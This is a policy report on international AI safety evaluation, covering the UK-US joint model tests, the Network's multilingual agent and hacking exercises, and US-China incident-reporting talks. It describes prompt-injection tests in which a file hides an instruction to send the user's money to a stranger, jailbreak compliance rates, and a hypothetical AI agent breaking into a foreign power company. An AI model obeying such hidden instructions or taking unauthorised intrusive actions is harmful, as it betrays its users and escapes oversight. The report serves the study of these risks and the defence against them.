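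African countries have the strongest reasons to pool their efforts from the start. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that only 26.8% of the African states they had data for showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Several countries have teams that respond to computer security incidents, but none had a dedicated AI safety institute. Kenya belongs to the Network but has not announced one. The paper proposes an African AI Safety Institute, an early warning system, test sets in more than 25 African languages, public education about AI, and a yearly forum under the African Union. The proposals would start from the human rights of the people most exposed to harm.

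Their list of dangers differs from the British institute's and includes altered audio clips that spread during Kenya's 2022 election, AI-generated hate speech during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, and dependence on American and Chinese companies for computing. Segun and colleagues worry that a narrow technical idea of safety would leave out such harms, which fall hardest on countries with weak institutions. A hate-speech filter that works in English is of little use in Tigrinya, and foreign institutes have little reason to test filters in that language. No African country would have to give up an existing institute to join a common one, and languages such as Swahili and Hausa are spoken across national borders.

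The institute's independence would need particular care because some of the risks in the paper come from governments, including the use of facial recognition against the opposition. Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe have raised that fear about cameras their authorities installed. A national institute in such a country could hardly publish a critical report on its own police, but a continental one might if no single government could dismiss its director or cut off its funding. An institute run by the African Union would still answer to the governments it had to criticise, so its founders would probably want universities and civil society groups on its board and some funding from other sources.

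## Testing together: the British-American tests and the international network

Governments can test models together while keeping separate testing budgets. Britain and the United States began doing so under an April 2024 agreement, and an international network of ten members has since published three larger joint tests. The partners have mainly shared methods for setting up tests, scoring them and interpreting the results.

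### The two-country tests of 2024

The British technology secretary and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed the agreement on 1 April 2024. It was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what both sides intend and is usually not binding. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes it as a more detailed basis for work that the two countries had announced in November 2023. The technology secretary told the UK Parliament that, among other plans, the institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures, and run at least one joint test on a model that was already public.

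The two institutes soon tested unreleased models too, each under its own agreement with the developer. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024 and sent the results to the American institute. That August, the American institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It planned to work with UK AISI on its feedback to both companies, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

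The first joint report, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, covered the model Anthropic released on 22 October. The institutes tested its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and, for biology, published only the American results. UK AISI often withholds sensitive findings, but the omission meant that outsiders could not compare the two countries' conclusions on one of the gravest risks.

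The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, thought the biology and safeguard results raised "alarming questions" about AI safety. The model had done well at biological research when the testers gave it specialist software. That is a reason for concern, but it does not show how much the model would help a novice make a weapon, which takes a human uplift study to measure.

In December the institutes published their tests of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Each institute again ran its own tests, but the two worked together on methods and interpreting the results. OpenAI saw the initial findings before it released the model.

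The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, which could have made it seem less capable than it was. Both institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Even so, NIST warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

Separate tests cover more of a model's abilities than two runs of the same test, and neither institute has to share its secret tasks. But neither result can be used to check the other. If American testers find a model poor at hacking and British testers find it good, the difference may come from the tasks or from how each institute set up the model.

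### After the change of government in Washington

The United States took no part in the joint test of AI agents that other institutes published in July 2025, but the institutes' later work shows that it did not permanently withdraw from joint testing. American representatives attended the Network's meeting that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The testers in the joint exercise also used software that the American centre, by then called CAISI, had written for one set of hacking tasks.

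A year later the British and American institutes tested a Chinese model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to let anyone download it within four days, so publishing quickly mattered more than being complete.

In one test, models had to turn known weaknesses in the Chrome browser's JavaScript software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But it failed in all 41 tasks to reach the final stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

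The other test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on the British institute's simulated company network. An expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

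The results were preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a few evaluations. The published assessment doesn't say which institute ran which evaluations. It includes a chart of the gap between the best American and Chinese models. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such information can make a race more dangerous, but the danger comes from a narrow lead, and the American lead here was wide.

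### The Network

NIST records that Raimondo announced the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its members date its establishment to that November. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Centre for Future Generations lists Germany and Italy, but not Kenya, among the parties to the Seoul agreement. Neither Germany nor Italy is now a member in its own right.

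In Seoul, governments and companies also agreed to develop shared thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. They were to confirm these by February 2025. The Network's published joint tests have dealt with the earlier question of how to measure a model's abilities in a way that other countries can trust.

The Network made measurement its stated focus in December 2025, when CAISI hosted the members in San Diego. They dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name probably made membership easier to defend in Washington, where the American institute had already removed "safety" from its own name.

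In February 2026 NIST reported that the Network's emerging consensus from San Diego reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". That month, before the AI summit in India, the Network's members published their areas of agreement and open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed its first guidance document. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for outside evaluators, such as firms that test a model for a bank, and builds on draft guidance from NIST. It covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers. The software is often another language model, so the guide recommends checking a sample of its grades against human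 judgement.

Its most useful advice for joint tests is to keep results comparable by always scoring answers with the same criteria and graders. Evaluators should also keep the prompt fixed if they want to know which model handles it better, but they may have to adapt it to each model if they want to find out the most a model can do, since a prompt that confuses a model reveals little about its abilities.

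The guide does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, human uplift studies or how to interpret results. These include much of the work that matters most to governments. Automated tests are a sensible place to start because members can discuss them without revealing secrets. The Network says it will turn to agents next.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises shorter papers that some members published at the same time. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. They can then run a cheap test and look deeper only if it finds something. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product instead of only the model inside it, since a customer-service agent, for example, also has tools and access to records.

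### Three joint tests

The Network's joint tests grew from a rehearsal with one model into a study of agents in nine languages:

| Published | Participants | Models | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with input from others | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public question sets, one of them in 14 languages | Much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| February 2025 | Ten, some with small roles | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages; hacking tests | Automated scorer often disagreed with people, most of all in Japanese |
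| July 2025 | Nine, without the US | Two as agents, two as judges, two in the hacking tests | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks | Agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average |

The three institutes in the first exercise met weekly to coordinate. They knew that two of the question sets were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but NIST explained that the aim was to learn how to test jointly, not to produce new findings about the model.

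Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore ran the language tests on its own platform, an AI model scored the answers, and people checked the scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated scorer disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. Models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway, which a careless scorer could count as a refusal.

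#### The agent test of July 2025

Singapore led the half of the third exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the half on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results but labels the models A to F instead of naming them.

In Singapore's half, an agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as an email program that sent nothing. Some tasks asked directly for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to handle badly. One asked the agent to post some messages from a file, one of which contained a password.

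Model A, the larger of the two, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language. Model B passed between 14% and 35%. In the previous exercise, which tested what models said rather than what they did, some pass rates reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but the drop suggests that a model may help commit a fraud even if it would refuse to explain one.

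An agent could also fail without doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or being unable to work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, and not all of Model A's failures, which made up 54% of its tasks, were frauds or leaks.

The Canadian team, for example, found that agents were harder to trick in Farsi than in English when an ordinary user's task contained a hidden malicious instruction. The team thought the agents were just worse at following the Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. An English-speaking tester who saw only the scores could easily have reported that the safeguards worked better in Farsi.

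Two more models, C and D, judged what the agents had done, and people then judged it independently. Across languages, Model C disagreed with the human verdict in an average of about 23% of cases and Model D in about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The models were usually more lenient than the people. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the model judges classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

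These results are good evidence that testers in one country miss part of the problem, since the automated judges were least reliable in languages that few staff in London or Washington are likely to speak. They are weaker evidence of how the languages rank, because each model attempted the tasks only once in each language, and a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

#### The hacking tests

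Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office's role as contributing technical expertise. The office gained its power to demand models a year later. The three teams gave two open-weight models 119 capture-the-flag tasks and allowed ten attempts at each. They began with the same settings, then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results.

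Most of the changes made little difference. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The choice of tasks mattered most, because both models did far worse on professional-level tasks than on easier ones. A statement that a model "solved 40% of hacking tasks" therefore means little unless the tester specifies the tasks.

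Temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less random, affected one model much more than the other, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which one. They report in their statistical analysis that Model E got worse at high temperatures, but they name Model F in their summary of key findings. The analysis is more likely to be right, since the charts and accompanying explanation also point to Model E.

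The testers also found faults in the test setup. Using a keyword search, they found signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on the easier tasks and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the model had to open, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Such mistakes make a model look less dangerous than it is. They are easier to spot when several teams read the records, as six did here.

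#### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues looked at who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran models at least once without leading. Canada and Kenya translated, checked and analysed results, but there is no record that either ran a model.

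Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its team labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought local risks into the test, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues treat the Kenyan team as an institute, with permanent staff and a multi-year mandate, but found no public sign that it has dedicated computing power.

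They conclude that contributing to a test does not enable a country to run one, and they want every participant to get direct access to the models and lead at least one part. Canada's example suggests that money is not the whole explanation, and the published reports can't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. But when the models are open-weight, the lead institutes have little reason to keep partners from running the tests. A partner that has run a test once can repeat it on the next model.

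It may need to, because Adan and colleagues found no further Network exercise by October 2026. Models have changed a lot since July 2025, so the scores from the third exercise are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The lessons about method still apply.

### When two institutes get different results

Suppose two institutes each give the same model the same hacking task ten times, and the model succeeds 3 times at the first institute and 6 times at the second. Ten attempts at each institute are too few to show that the institutes disagree, even though the second result is twice as high.

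What the institutes want to know is the underlying rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if they could run the task an enormous number of times. A 95% interval gives a range for that rate. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

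Here p is the share of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, the first part, p + z²/2n, is 0.3 + 0.192 = 0.492. The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096) = 0.343, and the divisor is 1.384. The lower limit is therefore (0.492 − 0.343)/1.384, or 11%, and the upper limit is (0.492 + 0.343)/1.384, or 60%. The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of attempts:

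| Runs | Successes | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First institute, 10 attempts | 3 | 30% | 11 to 60% |
| Second institute, 10 attempts | 6 | 60% | 31 to 83% |
| Both together, 20 attempts | 9 | 45% | 26 to 66% |
| First institute, 100 attempts | 30 | 30% | 22 to 40% |
| Second institute, 100 attempts | 60 | 60% | 50 to 69% |

The first two intervals overlap from 31% to 60%, so any rate in that range is compatible with both results. If the underlying rate were the same at both institutes, chance alone would divide their 9 combined successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

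Pooling the runs narrows the range to between 26% and 66%. That is still wide, but each institute gets a better estimate without running more tests. Pooling makes sense only if the institutes used the same version of the model, the same tools and limits, and the same scoring. If one of them gave the model twice as much time, the combined 45% might not be accurate for either set-up.

With 100 attempts each, the intervals no longer overlap, so luck alone doesn't explain the gap between the institutes' results. If the institutes agreed on their settings beforehand, they have only a few possible causes to check, such as a missing file on one institute's computers. Otherwise, almost anything could explain the gap.

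Whether two intervals overlap is only a rough guide to whether the models differ. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts and the best closed model in 7 of 10. Their intervals, 2 to 40% and 40 to 89%, just touch, but if the models were equally capable, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two best closed models, which succeeded 6 and 7 times.

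Repeating the same tasks helps only up to a point. In the July 2025 hacking tests, uncertainty about the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. By then the testers presumably knew fairly well how the models did on those tasks. They would have needed more tasks to learn about the models' hacking ability in general.

### What allies keep from each other

The joint tests mostly used public or translated tasks and simulated tools, which any member could see. Sharing is much harder for the most serious risks.

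The first is secrecy. Some tasks contain dangerous details, and some draw on intelligence about real attackers, which a government can give only to people with the right clearance. Britain and the United States have exchanged intelligence for decades, so they can probably share more of this material with each other than either could with all the other members.

A second obstacle is that the secrets often belong to a company. A developer that lets one institute test an unreleased model has not agreed to let others see the results. In 2024 both institutes had their own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which avoided the problem for Sonnet and o1. Other members of the network would need similar agreements or the developer's consent. Even the July 2025 report does not name the models tested, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

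The members also have different jobs. British or American testers may hesitate to report a fault to the EU AI Office, for example, because it could become part of a case against a developer. A general weakness in a testing method is easier to share.

Each additional partner that holds a set of test questions also increases the risk of a leak. Hackers could learn from leaked questions, and a test loses its value once its questions end up in a model's training data.

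Canada's institute has proposed what UK AISI describes as "selective disclosure". Evaluators would openly explain the purpose and methods of a test, but withhold dangerous data on weapons and hacking and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. Foreign experts could then criticise the design of the test, but they would still have to take the result on trust.

The separate tests of 2024 suggest how partners could reduce that problem. Each institute could run its own secret tasks, and both could also run a small shared set of ordinary tasks with identical settings. If they got similar scores on the shared tasks, a difference on the secret ones would more likely come from the tasks than from the equipment. The partners would exchange scores and explanations, but no weapon designs. This would add work just before a release, when testers already have little time.

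### Britain's plan to work with other middle powers

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Interest had grown after UK AISI's test of Anthropic's Mythos model. ARY News reports that she wanted these countries to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. She also promised to publish guidance on evaluating models in July, and the Network published it that month.

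Kendall said that the plan should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, home to five companies that control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI. She had good reason to be careful, because most of the models that Britain wants to test early belong to American companies. France, Germany and Canada can offer staff, money and languages, but when Anthropic withheld a model from every organisation outside the United States that September, closer cooperation among the middle powers could not have replaced that access.

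The plan looks more useful for models that anyone can download. The middle powers could have tested Kimi K3 once its weights were public, without permission from the US government or an agreement with the developer. They could divide the work by language and subject, pool their test runs and publish a result within days. Britain's tools and experience would save the others time, and Germany could take part even though it has no seat of its own in the Network.

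Developers might also find it harder to refuse early access if the four countries asked together than if Britain asked alone, but there is no sign yet that the four have made a joint request. Burnham later offered the institute's expertise to other countries, but his offer does not commit any of them to share their own tests in return.

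## The United States and China: safety contact between rivals

Members of the Network mostly trust one another but still withhold dangerous test questions and company secrets. The United States and China, whose companies build the most powerful models, trust each other much less. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but there was no sign of published rules for using it.

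### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association began in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it is an association of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it mainly as a voice for China in international discussions and a source of advice for the government.

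France's institute also links existing bodies, but two parts of the French government steer it jointly, and it has run models in the Network's tests. The Chinese association has many state-run members, but its own place in the government is unclear, and there is no sign that it tests models as a single body. The regulator is a separate body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which supervises the internet and requires companies to assess and register public chatbots before launching them.

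A foreign institute that wants to compare tests with China therefore has no obvious partner. Experts at a member body can discuss methods, but they presumably can't commit their government to anything. The loose structure does help academics keep meeting foreigners when relations between governments are bad.

China is not one of the Network's ten members, and there is no sign of a formal link between the Network and the association, but their experts do meet elsewhere. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a conference on research priorities in AI safety, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome that July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The steering committee included senior figures from Tsinghua, Shanghai Qi Zhi and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The listed contributors include staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes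 and the EU AI Office, but nobody from the American centre.

### American tests of Chinese models

American testers can examine many Chinese models without contact with China, because the developers let anyone download them. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 sets of tasks.

The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every set, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also tested how easily outsiders could misuse the models. In one test, agents read material containing a hidden malicious instruction, and those running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow it. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests,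 compared with 8% for the American models.

These warnings are useful to a company considering building an agent on DeepSeek. But CAISI also measured price, which has nothing to do with safety, and reported that one American model did similar work for 35% less on average. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. Such bias may matter a great deal to a reader, but it is a different kind of problem from an agent that obeys an attacker. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted.

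Critics have a good case that such tests serve competition as well as safety, because the centre's June 2025 mandate included both assessing foreign AI and protecting American companies from foreign regulation. Its numbers could still be accurate. Anyone can download the same models and check, which protects against bias better than the centre's own promises. The comparison with closed models is harder to repeat fairly, because an American model reached through its developer's website may have extra filters that a downloaded model lacks.

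In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. This test was narrower and easier to defend because the published assessment was about hacking. Kimi K3 performed well behind the best American models, a result that a Chinese laboratory could use even if Chinese officials dislike it. Testing jointly with an institute outside the United States also makes the choice of tasks less likely to reflect the interests of American companies.

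### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. A developer might send a strong model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The developer's model then gains some of the strong model's abilities at a fraction of the cost, without the developer ever seeing the strong model's weights. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

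On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of this kind against American models. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. It also accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story.

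Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. An AI company can see suspicious patterns in how customers use its model, such as thousands of accounts asking similar questions, but it can rarely publish the usage records. Resemblance between two models is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the internet contains a lot of text written by American chatbots, and a developer can train on it by accident.

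The accusation came from security agencies and was about theft, but it also affects safety work. Testers record how a frontier model answers thousands of hard questions, and distillers want the same records. An American institute that sent full transcripts to Chinese colleagues could be handing over training material. It could send only the scores and scoring rules, but a foreign expert would then find it harder to spot scoring mistakes.

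Distillation may also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, because the copier chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. Both countries would then have a safety problem as well as a commercial dispute. But a Chinese company is unlikely to discuss the problem openly while American officials are accusing it of theft.

### The agreement of September 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formalise it. The first session took place in the United States in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the two delegations. On 20 September Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a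 system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments' accounts, which the press reported the next day, did include an agreement. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House's account was much the same but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*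 (2026) relays the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

| Point | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-US AI Dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| Next round | In November | By November |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology | Artificial intelligence | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |
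| Military use, from the November summit | AI must stay under human control | No major military operation without a human involved |

The lack of a stated definition of "incident" matters more for safety than the name does. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

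Experts in the two countries already define an AI incident differently. The American guidance of October 2026 covers AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, count any event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm such as injury, damage to infrastructure or loss of property. A criminal who uses a chatbot to shut down a hospital causes an incident under the second definition but not the first. An agent that enters a foreign server without being told to, and does no damage, clearly falls under the first but may not fall under the second. Unless the governments settle on one definition, each may think the other has broken the agreement by staying silent about an incident.

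### What has happened since

The talks continued while the technology dispute got worse. On 2 and 3 November, US and Chinese military officials met in Washington for the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication. *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* (UA.News, citing the South China Morning Post) reports that the officials recognised the need for practical ways to communicate, and that the American side gave no details of any specific agreement. The group is separate from the AI dialogue, though it could end up handling an AI incident that looked like an attack.

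Bessent said in November that he expected the AI dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Safety institutes do this work, and it would be the first topic to which CAISSI and the Chinese association's members could clearly contribute.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The US Commerce Department also houses CAISSI, so a Chinese laboratory that shared a test method with CAISSI would be dealing with the department that restricts its access to chips.

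Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. China's account of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

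The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement on television. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's account named no limits on military systems, and that the Americans had not explained whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on a much narrower rule that was clearer about what it required: humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

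The AI exchange was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which says the two teams had been working out the agenda and the participants. Three days earlier, in the Chinese magazine Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri still described it as upcoming and proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. There is no public sign that the meeting took place or that the incident channel is working. An unannounced delay of a few weeks would mean little by itself. But the dialogue is part of the trade talks, and the current trade truce has a deadline in January. If those talks fail, the AI dialogue could fail with them for reasons unrelated to AI.

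### Verification, leads and restrictions

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that nobody can verify whether China keeps a commitment. The strength of this objection depends on the commitment. Nobody outside an army can check whether a human approved a strike, so Bessent's military understanding relies almost entirely on trust. A promise to keep an untested model out of internal use is nearly as hard to check in either country. But if a Chinese developer promised that its open-weight models would refuse to help make a pathogen, American testers could download the next one and test it. Chinese testers would find it harder to check an American company's promise about a closed model, because the company decides who gets access and which version they see.

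An incident notice needs even less verification. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told The Straits Times that the channel does not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to admit that they share some weaknesses. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), an essay by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, similarly argues that the United States can benefit from containing a cyber incident before it spreads through software both countries use, without having to trust China, share its best models or slow down. Zhang and Du acknowledge that the company or country that reports a failure bears the burden of disclosing it, while everyone else learns from it.

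Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the United States to keep its AI lead over China while also cooperating with it. In his September essay he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", and that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by maintaining its chip restrictions. He also wrote that pacing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China". The two aims are compatible, because a country with a large lead can slow down for safety and still stay ahead. That reasoning is less attractive to the country that is behind. China would be cooperating on a slowdown while the United States tried to keep it behind, and Anthropic would benefit.

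The Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Chinese officials say they take safety seriously and want talks, but object to any measure that would stop their companies from catching up. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing security conference that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. But if Beijing treats every restriction as containment, it can reject a sensible safety rule simply because the rule also slows a Chinese company.

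Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and at the Shenzhen summit he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Narrow exchanges are therefore the realistic option, but choosing which ones is difficult.

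### What rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risks of each kind of joint research. The work could speed up AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a weakness in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and on common protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

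The Singapore Consensus is more optimistic. Bengio and colleagues argue that participants can share much of what they learn from safety research with little or no competitive harm, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, a few months before American agencies accused Alibaba of copying American models. This is some evidence that experts can agree on research priorities despite the rivalry. It is weaker evidence that sharing does little competitive harm, because people who think sharing is too dangerous were less likely to take part.

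Applying the four risks to what testers and governments actually produce gives roughly this order, from the easiest to share to the hardest:

| Material | What both sides gain | Main risk | Suitable between rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack | A government could use one to excuse a real attack | Yes |
| Evaluation methods | Results that both sides can interpret | Better tests can also help developers improve their models | Yes, for general methods |
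| Verification tools | A way to check promises | Inspections can expose secrets | Yes for design, with more care in use |
| Test results on open-weight models | Early warning about models that both populations can use | Details can help attackers | Mostly |
| Test results on unreleased models | Earlier warning | They show who is ahead, and by how much | Rarely |
| Dangerous findings | A chance to prepare defences | The finding may work as a recipe | Only the warning and the defence |

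#### Incident notices

Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a training run. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American addresses and have good reason to suspect the American government. A useful notice would give the time, the addresses the agent used, the systems it reached, whether it is still running, and a person to call. It would also have to describe the weakness the agent used so that the power company could repair it. The Americans could provide all of this without revealing the model or how they trained it.

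The Chinese side would still have to consider whether the notice was true, because a government could blame a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. Chinese engineers could compare the notice with their own records and see whether the activity stopped. That wouldn't prove the intrusion was an accident, but a detailed notice within hours is more believable than a denial after the victim complains.

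Speed is the weak point, because officials cannot pass on what a company has not told them, and the American guidance on reporting is voluntary. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach almost three months after it happened. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, identified private companies as the missing part of the plan. Other countries have the same gap. Of the 24 that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

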